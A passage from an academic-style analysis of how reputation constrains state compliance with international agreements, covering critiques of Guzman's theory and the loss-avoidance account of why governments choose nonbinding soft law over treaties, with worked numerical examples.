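Lipson's appeal to convention is the best support for the assumption that breaking a treaty harms a state's reputation more than breaking a nonbinding agreement. Governments use treaties for the promises they most want others to rely on. Reliable governments then take more care to keep them, so breaking one is stronger evidence that a government is unreliable, and this gives governments more reason to take care. The convention can change. If respectable governments began to abandon treaties casually, a broken treaty would be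 weaker evidence against the state that broke it. If they almost never broke a nonbinding text, breaking it would come to harm a state's reputation almost as much as breaking a treaty.

### Keeping promises and being a good citizen

Guzman distinguishes a state's "compliance reputation" from its reputation for toughness or resolve, and he cites Keohane for the point that states have several reputational concerns. These concerns can conflict. Thompson notes that a government may break a treaty to look tough or to stand by an ally.

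A state's reputation can also suffer when it has broken no agreement. In the late 1970s, the Carter administration supported NATO's deployment of neutron bombs, then opposed it after European leaders had taken political risks at home to back the plan. According to Lipson, the administration then proposed Pershing II missiles for Europe and held to that plan despite large protests, partly to restore confidence in American leadership. Its allies doubted whether it would stand by them, rather than whether it kept its treaties.

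A reputation as a good global citizen differs from a reputation for compliance. A state earns it by treating others well, for example by cutting pollution, sheltering refugees or respecting its own people's rights, whether or not it has promised to. A state that signs almost nothing and keeps every promise it makes will have an excellent reputation for compliance, but may still be a poor citizen. A generous state will have a poor reputation for compliance if it signs every treaty it is offered and often falls short.

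The distinction helps with a puzzle about human rights treaties. In Guzman's account, a state values a reputation for compliance because it can get more in exchange for its promises. But governments seldom get concessions for promising to treat their own citizens well, and joining puts them at risk of being caught in a breach. *Rational Choice, Reputation, and Human Rights Treaties*, a review of Guzman's book in the *Michigan Law Review*, concludes that explaining why states join requires a broader idea of reputation than rational choice allows. An obvious possible reason is that states want to look like good citizens.

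Estimates of how much a promise puts at stake also need to keep the two reputations separate. Reputational exposure is the loss a party can expect from being seen to break a commitment, beyond the loss the act would have caused without the commitment. Suppose a government signs a nonbinding declaration against executing people for crimes they committed as children, and later carries out such an execution. Much of the foreign criticism would have come anyway, because people object to the execution itself. Counting all the criticism as reputational exposure would greatly overstate how serious a commitment the declaration was.

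The government's exposure can also include criticism of the execution itself, not only of the broken promise. Guzman and Meyer observe that nonbinding promises can shape expectations about what conduct is appropriate. If the declaration led more people to regard such executions as unacceptable, some of the criticism of the execution is due to the declaration and should be counted. The worked example leaves this out because it measures only what a breach reveals about whether a state keeps its word.

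## Why reputation may constrain governments less than the theory says

The calculation that put the loss from breaking a treaty at 79 assumed that each state has a single reputation, which every government consults before every later deal, and that whoever breaks the treaty bears the whole loss. Critics of the theory reject both assumptions, and some doubt that anyone can say how large the loss is.

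### One reputation or several

Downs and Jones think that governments keep a separate estimate of another state's reliability for each kind of agreement. If every breach harmed a state's prospects in all its agreements, states would break fewer of them than they do, and each state would be about equally reliable in all of them. But the same state can be reliable in one agreement and unreliable in another. When Downs and Jones wrote, the United States had paid its NATO bills but was behind on its UN dues. Staff at each organisation knew about the US record at the other, but planned according to its record at their own.

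Their explanation is that the burden of complying changes over time, and in different ways for different agreements. A mild recession, for example, may affect a government's loan repayments differently from its compliance with a pesticide treaty. Observers can therefore learn from a breach only about agreements that the same kind of pressure would affect.

How much the state values each agreement also matters. Suppose an alliance brings a state a net benefit of 40 a year and a fishing treaty a net benefit of 2. If a crisis adds 10 to the burden of each, the state will keep the alliance and break the fishing treaty. Its allies have little reason to worry, because they already knew it would give up a minor treaty long before an important one. But if it broke the alliance, its fishing partners should expect it to break their treaty too.

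When a small Haitian force turned away American troops who were trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a UN mission, an American policy maker called it "a blow to American credibility". Downs and Jones answer that German officials did not need reassurance about the American security guarantee, since it would never have occurred to them that the United States valued its commitment in Haiti as much as its commitment to Germany.

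In trade agreements and alliances, a state can cheat one partner and not the others. If it cheats its most important partner, all the lesser ones have reason to be alarmed, whereas if it cheats a minor partner, only those of similar or lower importance do. Reputation therefore protects strong states more than weak ones, even though weak states need the protection more.

States sometimes respond to a breach in one field by acting in another, as when they imposed sanctions on Iraq for violating its agreement on weapons inspections. Downs and Jones see this as coercion rather than lost trust. A government that had lost trust would cut back cooperation where it had the most to lose from another breach, while a government trying to coerce would cut back where the violator had the most to lose. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because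 of its human rights record, but it made no such threat about arms or environmental agreements.

Guzman answers that the effect of a breach spreads like ripples on a lake, strongest at the point of impact and weaker further out. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, quotes this comparison and objects that a breach can even raise trust in other areas. A government may break a treaty because it dislikes the policy in it, not because it takes promises lightly. If a Green party comes to power, for example, other states may expect it to break a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation but to keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did.

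Guzman's second answer is stronger. Even if a state's reputations were completely separate, which he finds implausible, it would lose more from a breach in the fields it cares about than it would with a single reputation. Suppose that a perfect record is worth 80 to a state in trade and 20 in environmental matters, and that others judge it by its last ten promises, five in each field. With a single reputation, one breach lowers its record by 10 percentage points in both fields, so it loses 10. With separate reputations, a breach in trade lowers its trade record by 20 points, so it loses 16, while it loses only 4 from an environmental breach.

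The gain depends on how much evidence each field produces. If eight of the ten promises had been about trade, a trade breach would lower the trade record by 12.5 points and the resulting loss would be 10, the same as with a single reputation. Observers have plenty of evidence about how governments behave in trade, so the extra protection there may be small.

Downs and Jones also concede that their account is demanding, because observers must track how much each state values each agreement and what might tempt it to break them. Governments may draw cruder conclusions. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, cites the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, who argues that people tend to attribute an adversary's bad behaviour to its character and its good behaviour to circumstances. If so, a breach would damage a rival's reputation widely, but complying would earn it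 little credit. However, Downs and Jones report that the literature contains virtually no examples of a breach in one field ruining a state's reputation in every other, which supports the view that reputations are narrow.

### Governments with little time left

Breaking a treaty may harm a state much more than it harms the government that decides to break it. Brewster points out that the state will last indefinitely, while the government may have only a few years left in office. In the example that produced the figure of 79, a state that broke a treaty lost 19.6 each year, starting the next year. A government that expects to leave office in two years and ignores any later losses counts only about 28 of that total. It will therefore break the treaty for a gain of 50, though a state with an unlimited future would not. The government would keep the treaty only if it expected at least five more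 years in office.

The influence of reputation should also vary during a government's time in office. A president may care more about the country's reputation abroad in the first year of a term than in a re-election year. Party loyalty lengthens a leader's time horizon somewhat, but the party has to win elections too. A dictator may look decades ahead when secure but only a month ahead during an uprising. Scholars cannot infer a government's horizon from how long it lasted. Gerhard Schröder was chancellor of Germany from 1998 to 2005, but most commentators thought he was unlikely to win the 2002 election, and he may have agreed with them.

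The best reply is that a government hoping to conclude a major agreement next year will itself bear some of the loss from a breach. Nineteenth-century governments similarly settled old defaults when they were considering new loans. This answers the objection for governments with a negotiation ahead of them, but does little to answer it for a government about to leave office, or for one that would gain from the breach before the next election and lose from it afterward.

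### What a new government inherits

A change of government can also shorten the loss itself. Elections are easy to observe from abroad, so other states may not judge the next government by the last one's record. If they treat a new government as a fresh start, the estimate that fell from 70 to 23 percent after a breach returns to 70 when the violator leaves office. If there is a one-in-four chance of this each year, the loss of 79 shrinks to about 29, even for a government that cares about the distant future.

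Brewster's example is the damage to America's reputation from the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators regarded as a violation of the Geneva Conventions. How long the damage lasts depends on what other states blame. If they blame the administration's own views, a new president with different views can repair it fairly easily. If they blame American voters for tolerating the policy, repair will take several elections of more moderate leaders. If they blame a constitution that gives presidents great discretion in wartime, repair may require constitutional change or a long record of restraint.

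If a reputation belongs to the state rather than to whoever governs it, a single government can do little to improve or damage it, and so has little reason to consider it. In Brewster's view, such a reputation probably indicates how a state will behave but does not cause that behavior.

Blandford replies that foreigners can't observe how seriously a new government takes its commitments, so they will rarely revise their view until they have strong new evidence that it complies. He adds that in several of the states the West found most threatening in 2011, including China, Iran and North Korea, much the same people had long made the decisions. Guzman says only that a new regime's ability to escape the old one's stigma depends on the circumstances.

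Blandford's reply applies best to closed regimes, and Brewster's objection to democracies, whose changes of government everyone can see. If both are right, a bad reputation will last longer for an autocracy, while an elected government can more easily leave office with a bad reputation that its successor can shed.

### When members cannot afford to lose the violator

Guzman relies on reputation most for treaties that protect public goods, such as a stable climate. Brewster thinks reputation works worst for these treaties. States usually penalize an unreliable state by excluding it from later agreements or making it harder to join. But a climate treaty needs as many polluters as possible. If a member of the Kyoto Protocol missed its target and the others shut it out of the next environmental agreement, the exclusion would harm the climate more than the breach did. She thinks it may make more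 sense to offer the violator aid or an easier target, which would do little to deter violations. Similarly, a state expelled from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would no longer be obliged not to build a bomb.

Concern for reputation may even weaken a treaty that sets targets before anyone breaks it. A government that fears missing its target can protect its reputation by staying out, or by negotiating for a target it is sure to meet.

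Guzman would reply that a loss of trust carries over into fields where exclusion does hurt the violator, such as trade. But Brewster notes that he admits this effect across fields may be quite weak. A more modest reply is that members can distrust a state without excluding it. They could demand closer monitoring of its emissions, which would burden the violator without harming the climate, but this is a mild penalty.

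### A loss that can explain any outcome

Brewster's last objection, about method, is that Guzman's book supports opposite readings of the same violation. In 2002, the Bush administration raised tariffs on steel, breaking World Trade Organization rules. On one reading, this damaged the reputation of the United States, because it suggested that the country might disregard any agreement, whether on trade, security or human rights, for many administrations to come. On the other, it did almost no damage, because other states learned only how one administration treated politically sensitive industries.

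If the reputational loss is assumed to be large whenever a state complies and small whenever it doesn't, the theory can explain any outcome. Brewster compares reputation used this way to an error term, the part of a statistical model that accounts for whatever the other variables don't explain.

This objection weakens claims about how much reputation matters more than it weakens the claim that reputation matters at all. Brewster herself says the problem would not be serious if Guzman argued only that reputation makes some difference. The theory also includes comparisons that evidence could contradict, such as the claim that a clear breach damages a state's reputation more than an ambiguous one. Guzman has called current understanding of reputation "primitive" and asked for quantitative research. Until researchers measure reputational losses, though, the lack of another apparent reason is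 not enough to attribute a particular act of compliance to reputation.

### Two partners or many

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner accept that governments care about their reputations, and they use reputation and retaliation to explain why a state keeps a treaty with a single partner. But they are sceptical of treaties among many states, because the victim of a breach almost always has to enforce the treaty itself. They argue that for punishment to work among many states, every member would have to commit itself to punishing every violator, every member that failed to punish a violator, and so on.

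Guzman argues that they are inconsistent because they rely on reputation when there are two states and drop it when there are more, without showing why it should stop working. Once they set aside both reputation and reciprocity, a state's conduct today no longer affects what happens to it tomorrow, and each state is back in a game played only once, in which everybody cheats. Their pessimism about large treaties therefore comes from leaving out reputation and reciprocity, not from assuming that states are rational.

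One reason given for caution about the theory is that states comply with some treaties more than others. Guzman answers that treaties differ in how much states can gain by breaking them, so compliance would vary even if every breach did the same reputational damage.

Guzman is right about the inconsistency, but a narrower version of their doubt still holds. The two parties to a border treaty watch each other closely because each would suffer from the other's breach. A member of a treaty with 150 others has less reason to investigate a distant member's conduct. More states could think worse of a state that violates the larger treaty, but each may pay less attention to the breach.

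The two sides also disagree about why governments argue so much about legality if law has so little effect. Before invading Iraq in 2003, for example, the United States worked hard to win the Security Council's support. Goldsmith and Posner say that such talk convinces nobody but that every state has to engage in it, because refusing would mark a state as uncooperative. Guzman asks why a state would mind looking uncooperative if its reputation had no effect on what others did.

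The way governments defend themselves gives his question some support. Morse and Pratt (2019) argue that states justify or contest alleged violations to limit the damage to their reputations. But offering a justification takes little effort, so the habit suggests only that governments expect some reputational damage, which may be small.

### Joining a treaty to belong

Alex Geisinger and Michael Ashley Stein, who call for a broader idea of reputation in their review *Rational Choice, Reputation, and Human Rights Treaties*, also consider Guzman's suggestion that states join human rights treaties because they have come to care about the rights of other countries' citizens. That may explain why some governments propose these treaties, but not why governments whose practices the treaties condemn join them. A state that wants to keep using child labour gains nothing from other states' promises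 to stop.

Geisinger and Stein think that states which cooperate regularly come to want each other's esteem. A government joins a treaty when the approval it expects outweighs the burden of joining and complying, and it is more inclined to join the more it wants to belong to the group. They find traces of this idea in Guzman's own book, where he explains South Africa's decision to give up its nuclear weapons partly by its wish to stop being a "global pariah". Being despised by other states is different from having them doubt its promises.

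Geisinger and Stein's main example is the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in December 2006. Only about 40 of the UN's 192 members had domestic disability laws during the negotiations, and most disabled people lived in developing countries. The convention did not require rich states to pay for poorer ones to comply, and nobody made loans or aid conditional on joining. Even so, fifteen states had ratified it by February 2008. Geisinger and Stein class fourteen of them as developing, including Hungary, which was already a member of the European Union.

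Stein, who took part in the negotiations for five years, and a co-author infer from what delegates said that governments wanted to act as other governments did. This testimony is useful, but statements at a UN meeting are weak evidence of motive. Pressure from disability organisations at home could have produced the same pattern.

*Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that most members of the court risk almost nothing by joining because they rarely send troops abroad. They still gain credit for joining, while the United States loses some by staying out. Guzman's theory gives no credit for a promise that requires no sacrifice, so the credit must be for something other than reliability.

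This broader idea of reputation explains why states join treaties better than why they comply with them. If other states reward a government for signing, that government can collect the reward and change nothing at home. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway has argued that states may join human rights treaties without intending to comply, and has raised the possibility that joining makes violations worse. Others dispute this, and Geisinger and Stein consider the question unresolved. Including esteem also worsens the problem of method that Brewster raises, because scholars can then cite one more unmeasured reputation after the fact.

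### Whether other states will act

Thompson thinks that Guzman's own qualifications leave reputation with too small a role. Under them, reputation does little to restrain governments facing large temptations, aggressive governments that don't expect to need others' trust, or outcasts with no good name left to lose. If reputation is only a thumb on the scale, as Guzman puts it, something else has to deter the most serious breaches, and Thompson suggests punishment by other states.

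The sanctioners' dilemma makes punishment uncertain too. Thompson expects sanctions to be most feasible when the punisher is much stronger than the violator and the breach is flagrant. Neither condition holds when a powerful state breaks an ambiguous rule.

A state may punish a violator to improve its own reputation, since punishing makes it look law-abiding as well as tough. It gains more when more states are watching, which may offset the temptation to leave punishment to others. How far this helps depends on whether some powerful state wants such a reputation.

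Blandford offers a different defence, disputing Guzman's earlier view that law is unlikely to affect matters such as arms agreements and the laws of war. He argues that when a state breaks a promise about security, others conclude that it is dangerous as well as unreliable. They may form alliances against it, build up their own weapons, or withhold informal help such as the use of bases and airspace. This can harm the state far more than getting a worse deal in its next treaty. He thinks, for example, that Soviet violations of the Allies' wartime agreements helped cement the alliances that favoured the United States at the start of the Cold War.

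It is hard to tell how much of this reaction comes from the broken promise. States would arm against an aggressive neighbour even if it had never signed anything. Blandford accepts that the use of force is alarming in itself, but argues that breaking a security agreement also draws attention to the threat, shows that the state won't accept limits it once agreed to, and gives other governments an obvious point at which to act together. Only this additional reaction is reputational exposure, and it is hard to separate from the rest in his historical cases.

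### Where reputation should bind most and least

The theory and the objections to it imply that reputation should have very uneven effects. The table lists the conditions that matter.

| | Reputation should bind most | Reputation should bind least |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice needed to comply | Small | Very large |
| Government's horizon | Expects years in office and has deals to negotiate soon | Expects to leave soon |
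| Next government | Others expect the same conduct | Others expect a fresh start |
| Field | Trade and security, where the pressures that cause a breach also affect other agreements | Environment and human rights, where they mostly don't |
| Value of the agreement to the state | High | Low |
| Injured partner | Powerful | Small |
| State's existing record | New state or regime, or a good name worth protecting | Already notorious, or known to be unreliable in this field |
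| Response to a violator | Others can exclude it without harming themselves | Others need it to take part |
| The breach | Clear and public | Ambiguous, hidden or disputed |

New states and regimes are a special case because they do not yet have a separate record in each field, so one breach may affect their standing in all of them. Downs and Jones think that such states therefore comply more carefully at first, and that others test them with minor agreements before trusting them with important ones. The effect fades as their records build up, which happens quickly in trade and slowly in defence, where allies seldom have to prove their reliability.

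Law can also fail more often in a field where reputation strongly supports compliance. Downs and Jones count security among the fields where reputation does most to support compliance, while Guzman expects law to fail there more often than in trade. Both can be right, because breaking a security treaty may damage a state's reputation more than breaking a trade agreement and still be worth it if the state believes its survival is at stake.

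## Choosing a nonbinding text to limit the cost of breaking it

If breaking a treaty harms a state's reputation more than breaking a nonbinding text, a treaty gives the state more reason to keep its promise. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman 2003, a draft of an article published in 2005) explains why states may still prefer a nonbinding text, even when both sides want the promise kept. A state will sometimes break its promise whatever it has signed, and the greater harm to its reputation then hurts the violator without benefiting its partner. Guzman and Meyer call this the loss avoidance theory and use it to explain some soft law.

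### Penalties that nobody collects

If a firm fails to deliver some machinery and has to pay its customer $1 million in damages, the customer gains what the firm loses. Apart from lawyers' fees, the two together lose nothing from the payment, so the prospect of damages doesn't reduce what the deal is worth to them jointly when they sign the contract. It matters only because it makes the firm more likely to deliver.

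States almost never promise to pay each other money if they break an agreement. Guzman gives the hypothetical example of Russia breaking an agreement with the United States to reduce nuclear stockpiles. Governments around the world would then trust Russia less. The United States would gain only a more accurate idea of how far to trust Russia, which Guzman thinks is worth a small fraction of what Russia would lose. Russia's loss of reputation is a negative-sum sanction, a penalty that harms the violator more than it benefits the other party. Retaliation is also negative-sum, because it harms both sides.

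Reciprocity is closer to money damages. When a state stops complying because its partner has stopped, it no longer bears the burden of compliance, and the partner loses the benefit. Some value moves from the violator to the victim, though the victim's gain may not equal the violator's loss. Guzman suggests that this may be why states normally keep the right to reciprocate, which they could sign away, but are slow to accept tribunals.

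### Three cases

Suppose two states agree to limit their catch in a shared fishery. In most years, both keep to the limits whether or not the text is binding. In a poor year, one government is tempted to let its fleet overfish, and the extra damage to its reputation from breaking a treaty is just enough to stop it. In a disastrous year, with its ports facing ruin, it lets the fleet overfish even if the text is a treaty.

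| What the state would do | Effect of choosing a treaty over a nonbinding text |
|---|---|
| Comply under either form | None |
| Comply with a treaty but break a nonbinding text | The agreement survives, and both sides gain |
| Break either one | The violator loses more, and nobody gains |

When they negotiate, the two governments don't know which kind of year is coming. They should choose a treaty if poor years are common enough, compared with disastrous ones, for its benefit in poor years to outweigh the extra loss in disastrous years.

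### Guzman's example

Guzman illustrates this trade-off with a numerical example. The example concerns a clause that lets either state take the other to a tribunal, but he says the analysis would be the same for the choice between a treaty and soft law. Countries A and B make an agreement about their environmental policies. If both comply, each gets 5. If both break the agreement, each gets 0. If only one breaks it, the other loses 5 and the violator gets N, which varies with events such as a recession or a shift in domestic politics.

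The tribunal can only declare that a state has broken the agreement. That is still a penalty, because other governments often can't tell which side of a dispute is at fault and can learn this from a neutral ruling. Guzman assumes that a state loses 2 in reputation if it loses before the tribunal, and that without a tribunal it loses no reputation for a breach. He also assumes that N is the same for both countries, so that when one breaks the agreement the other does too.

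| | Chance of compliance | Each state's payoff from compliance | Each state's payoff from breach | Expected value for each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tribunal | 50% | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Tribunal with a small effect on compliance | 60% | 5 | −2 | 2.2 |
| Tribunal with a larger effect on compliance | 70% | 5 | −2 | 2.9 |

In the second row, the tribunal prevents one breach in five, but both states are worse off with it. They gain 0.5 from the extra compliance and lose 0.8 from the penalties in the 40 percent of cases where the agreement fails anyway. In the third row, they gain 1.0 and lose 0.6. If p is the chance of compliance with a tribunal, the two options are equally good when 5p − 2(1 − p) = 2.5, so the tribunal is worth having only if it raises compliance above about 64 percent.

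The same reasoning gives a general condition for choosing a treaty. Let G be what each state gains if both comply. Let p₁ be the chance of compliance under a treaty and p₀ the chance under a nonbinding text. Let h be what each state loses when the agreement fails under a treaty (hard law), and s what it loses when a nonbinding text (soft law) fails. The states should choose a treaty if

p₁·G − (1 − p₁)·h > p₀·G − (1 − p₀)·s.

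Rearranging the terms gives

(p₁ − p₀)·(G + s) > (1 − p₁)·(h − s).

This version matches the three cases. In a given year, the chance that only a treaty would hold is p₁ − p₀, and the treaty then brings the gain G and avoids the loss s. The chance that neither form would hold is 1 − p₁, and the treaty then adds h − s to the loss. Years in which both forms would hold do not affect the comparison.

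Breaking a nonbinding text probably does some damage. Guzman sets this damage, s, to zero for simplicity, which favours the weaker form. If s is 1 in his example, the nonbinding option is worth 2, and the stronger form needs to raise compliance to only 57 percent.

### Which agreements should be nonbinding

How many breaches the stronger form prevents depends on how the temptation to breach varies. In Guzman's game, a state whose partner complies gets 5 for complying and N for breaking the agreement. It breaks the agreement when N is above 5 if there is no tribunal, and when N is above 7 if there is one. The tribunal therefore changes its decision only when N is between 5 and 7. Guzman doesn't specify how N varies, but two simple assumptions reproduce his figures. If N is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 10, it is between 5 and 7 a fifth of the time, and the tribunal raises compliance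 to 70 percent. If the range is −5 to 15, N is between 5 and 7 only a tenth of the time, and compliance rises to 60 percent.

States should therefore prefer soft law where breach is likely and a treaty would prevent few breaches, either because temptations are very large or because they vary widely. This makes the prediction about important agreements surprising. If every payoff in the 70 percent version doubles while the penalty stays at 2, the advantage of a tribunal falls from 0.4 to 0.2, because a fixed loss of reputation deters less when there is more to gain from cheating.

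Guzman (2002) made an earlier version of this argument, confined to tribunals, in *The Cost of Credibility*. He predicts that clauses giving tribunals jurisdiction will be more common in low-stakes agreements than in high-stakes ones, and more common in agreements among many states than between two. They should also be more common when tribunals are accurate, since a mistaken ruling penalises a state that kept its word, and when the parties are about equally likely to break the agreement.

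States can also reduce the expected loss by promising less. In another of Guzman's examples, the United States and India negotiate an agreement to help American firms run customer telephone services from India. The best terms would be worth 100 to the two countries together, but there is a 50 percent chance that Washington will give in to domestic opposition and break them, which would damage its reputation by 30. The agreement is then worth 85. Weaker terms, perhaps without American money for training, would be worth 95 but carry only a 10 percent risk of breach, so their value after allowing for the reputational loss is 92. The two governments choose the weaker terms. (The 100 and the 95 must already allow for the harm that a breach does to the deal itself.)

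The available counts are weak evidence of whether states reason this way, because they are compatible with Guzman's theory and with most others. Guzman examined 100 treaties from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that 20 committed their members in advance to a ruling by a neutral third party. Koremenos (2007), in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, found some provision for resolving disputes in about half of the agreements in a random sample from four issue areas. She counted any such provision, while Guzman excluded clauses that provide only for negotiation or conciliation.

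Koremenos's later work on punishment provisions gives a better test, with mixed results. These provisions are rare in agreements between two states, as Guzman would expect, although reciprocity could also explain this. But she also found them more often where states had strong incentives to cheat, while the loss avoidance theory implies that states should hesitate to add penalties where breach is likely. The finding doesn't refute the theory, because her comparison includes agreements that nobody wants to break, which need no penalties. A sharper test would compare agreements where the temptation to cheat is moderate with those where it is overwhelming.

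### Is the lost reputation wasted?

Guzman's theory requires that the violator's loss leave the parties worse off as a group, but some of that loss is a gain to other states. In the worked example on reputation, a state that had broken a treaty lost 19.6 on each new promise, and its later partners saved the same amount. If those partners are outsiders, the two states that made the treaty are still worse off together, as the theory requires. If the next partner is the state that suffered the breach, it recovers some of the value. In a treaty that nearly every state has joined, most future partners are also members, so much of what the violator loses goes to other members. This is one reason to expect stronger commitments in large agreements.

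Guzman's example also has a penalty for breaking the agreement but no reward for keeping it. If other governments judge a state by the evidence, a treaty that can lower their estimate of its reliability can also raise it. Of the 1,000 states in the worked example, 845 keep the treaty and can then get about 87.5 for each new promise, while 155 break it and can get 67.9. The average is 84.5, the same as such a state could get before anyone had seen whether it would keep the treaty. Two governments that know no more about their own reliability than outsiders do would therefore expect to lose nothing, on average, by putting their reputations at risk in a treaty.

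A government that knows it is unreliable can expect about 79.7 for each new promise after signing a treaty and about 82.9 after signing a nonbinding text. A reliable government can expect about 86.6 after a treaty and 85.2 after a nonbinding text. On these numbers, soft law attracts the governments most likely to break their word, and partners who understood this would be suspicious of any government that asked for it.

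Guzman notes that states may refuse to deal at all with a state they distrust enough. Both sides then lose bargains that would have benefited them, so a fall in trust may do more harm than an equal rise does good. The size of the difference depends on how often states refuse to deal with a partner, which Guzman doesn't estimate.

The third case is also hard to reconcile with Guzman's account of reputation, in which breaking a promise under overwhelming temptation does no damage because everybody expected it. Breaches that even a treaty can't prevent are mostly of this kind, so most of them can damage the violator's reputation only if outsiders underestimate the temptation. That must often happen, since governments rarely know each other's domestic pressures well, but the wasted loss of reputation is smaller than the example suggests.

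Retaliation supports the theory better because punitive tariffs leave both economies poorer. But Guzman points out that leaders who impose sanctions may gain politically even though their citizens pay for them. If so, the punishment resembles a transfer, at least from the leaders' point of view, and they have less reason to avoid a treaty.

### Whose losses the negotiators count

Guzman assumes that negotiators look for the agreement with the greatest total value and then divide the gains through concessions. The state more likely to break the agreement would have to offer concessions to get a weaker form if its partner preferred a treaty. Guzman and Meyer therefore expect that a state that agrees to a nonbinding text can demand stricter terms in return.

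A simpler possibility is that each government protects its own interests. The likely violator refuses to sign a treaty, and if it has more bargaining power, its partner accepts a nonbinding text and gets nothing in exchange. The total value of the agreement plays no part in that decision. Negotiators may also have their own interests. Guzman acknowledges that if they badly want to conclude any agreement, even an empty one, it may be better to make them choose between an effective agreement and none.

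The two accounts differ on what the potential victim wants. If the parties are maximising joint value, the potential victim should also prefer the nonbinding text, or get something in return for accepting it. If the likely violator is protecting itself, the potential victim should object to the nonbinding text but fail to get a binding one. Negotiating records could show which happens more often, but Guzman cites none. He intends his theory to supplement other explanations, not replace them.

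The assumption of joint value also affects what Guzman infers from existing agreements. In 1998, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a declaration on basic workers' rights, with some monitoring but no sanctions. Guzman presumes that the members left out enforcement because they thought the extra compliance wasn't worth the losses, so he treats the omission as evidence against adding trade sanctions later. Campaigners have argued the opposite, that governments should be allowed to use trade sanctions because nothing else enforces these rights.

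He is right that governments that accepted a declaration without sanctions did not agree to sanctions. But this doesn't show that leaving sanctions out was best for the members as a group, let alone for their workers. A government that mistreats workers would want sanctions left out whether or not they were worth having.

### Loss avoidance or an easy way out

Many writers give a simpler explanation for soft law, that it leaves states free to change their minds. Guzman thinks this argument mostly fails because soft law also frees the other state, and each state wanted the other to keep its promise. Easier exit would benefit the parties jointly only if treaties deterred too many breaches, which he finds implausible given how weak the penalties for breach are.

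The two explanations differ over the second of the three cases, in which a state would keep a treaty but break a nonbinding text. Someone who wants an easy exit sees that breach as the benefit of soft law, whereas Guzman sees it as a drawback that states accept to avoid wasted penalties in the third case. Both explanations predict that states will choose soft law when they think they may later want to break the agreement, so observing that they do can't show which is right.

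Guzman and Meyer also reject the idea that states choose soft law because they dislike risk. A state has thousands of legal commitments, so it can judge each one by its average return, as an investor with many different shares can. Soft law also makes the partner's conduct less certain, so it may not reduce risk at all. The comparison with an investor works for a fishing quota but less well for a commitment on which a state's survival depends, because no collection of other agreements would make up for the failure of that commitment.

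Money damages offer a better way to tell the two explanations apart. Damages would make a promise more credible without wasting anything, so states that wanted only to avoid waste should welcome them, while states that wanted an easy exit should dislike them as much as any other penalty. States hardly ever agree to pay damages. The only non-commercial exception Guzman knew of was the European Union, where courts could order payments in limited circumstances.

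He offers no firm explanation for this reluctance. He suggests that governments may find it politically awkward to pay a foreign state or accept its money, or may doubt that damages would deter violators or that anyone would pay. These are reasonable guesses, and the last is especially plausible, since a state that violates a treaty can also refuse to pay damages. Still, a government's wish to protect itself explains the reluctance at least as well as two governments' shared wish to avoid waste.

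Bilateral investment treaties fit Guzman's argument better. They require a government that seizes a foreign investor's property to pay compensation, usually after a tribunal rules against it. They made up 12 of the 20 treaties with mandatory dispute settlement in his sample. States seem more willing to accept tribunals where the penalty is a payment. But the money goes to private investors, and a government eager to attract foreign capital may have had little choice about the terms.

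### Why there is not more soft law

The theory has most trouble explaining why soft law isn't more common. A government can adjust the strength of its promise by making the terms vague, leaving out monitoring, adding an escape clause or refusing a tribunal. Raustiala argues that if bindingness were just another such adjustment, governments would have little reason to care about it in particular. In fact, they care a great deal and take pains to signal which of their agreements are binding. Guzman wrote that there is "no stark difference" between hard and soft law, but Raustiala thinks governments' behaviour shows otherwise.

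Guzman's reply on Opinio Juris, *Why Isn't There More Soft Law?*, starts from the Rio Declaration, a nonbinding environmental text with few clear obligations, and describes two ways to strengthen it. States could keep it nonbinding and write precise duties, or keep the vague wording and make it a treaty. The second seems more common, at least for some prominent agreements, such as the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer.

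He answers that states apparently prefer to strengthen a commitment by making it more formal rather than more precise, presumably because formality gives them a better balance of benefits and losses. He concedes that he has no satisfying explanation for this preference, and suggests that Raustiala's puzzle may simply reveal something about what states want.

That reply doesn't rescue the theory, because Guzman infers the preference from the pattern he is trying to explain. If states had mostly signed precise nonbinding texts, he could have said that they prefer precision. The loss avoidance theory explains why a state might weaken a promise, but by itself it doesn't explain which part the state will weaken. Vagueness may protect a violator better than soft law does, since it is hard to prove that a state broke a vague treaty, but vague duties are also harder to rely on. Without knowing the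 size of each effect, we can't use the theory to rank vagueness and soft law.

Guzman also doubts whether the pattern exists. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) give that doubt some support in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, the first empirical study of American nonbinding agreements. The study uses two databases with more than 3,000 of these agreements, so soft law is clearly not rare in US practice. But that total doesn't show how many of the texts dealt with important matters, and Guzman's reply concerns large, high-profile agreements among many states.

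Raustiala explains the choice between a treaty and a nonbinding text through domestic politics, citing the need for legislative approval and campaigners who want a "real" treaty because they expect international law to work like domestic law. The loss avoidance theory leaves out both influences because it treats each state as a single actor. Guzman deliberately left out domestic politics to isolate his own argument, but he accepted that it was surely part of the explanation.

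## Other reasons states choose nonbinding texts

The loss avoidance theory compares the value of a treaty with that of a nonbinding text once both states have signed. But governments first have to agree on the text and get it approved. A treaty usually takes longer, involves more people and attracts more attention, and several rival explanations of soft law start from these differences.

### Delay and publicity

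In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson argues that states choose informal agreements to conclude them quickly, to keep them out of view and to avoid ratification. The 1963 treaty that limited nuclear tests took eight years to conclude. SALT II took seven and still did not get through the Senate. By early 1991, the United States and the European Community had given up on a special treaty on mergers and antitrust, which would have needed approval from Congress and the member states. They discussed exchanging information and meeting regularly instead.

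Ratification delays can make a nonbinding text worth more to states than a treaty. In Guzman's numerical example, the stronger form of agreement was worth 2.9 to each state and the weaker form 2.5. Suppose that these are yearly values and the discount factor is 0.8. If both forms started at once, the treaty would be worth 14.5 and the nonbinding text 12.5. If ratification takes a year, the treaty is worth only 11.6, which is less than the nonbinding text.

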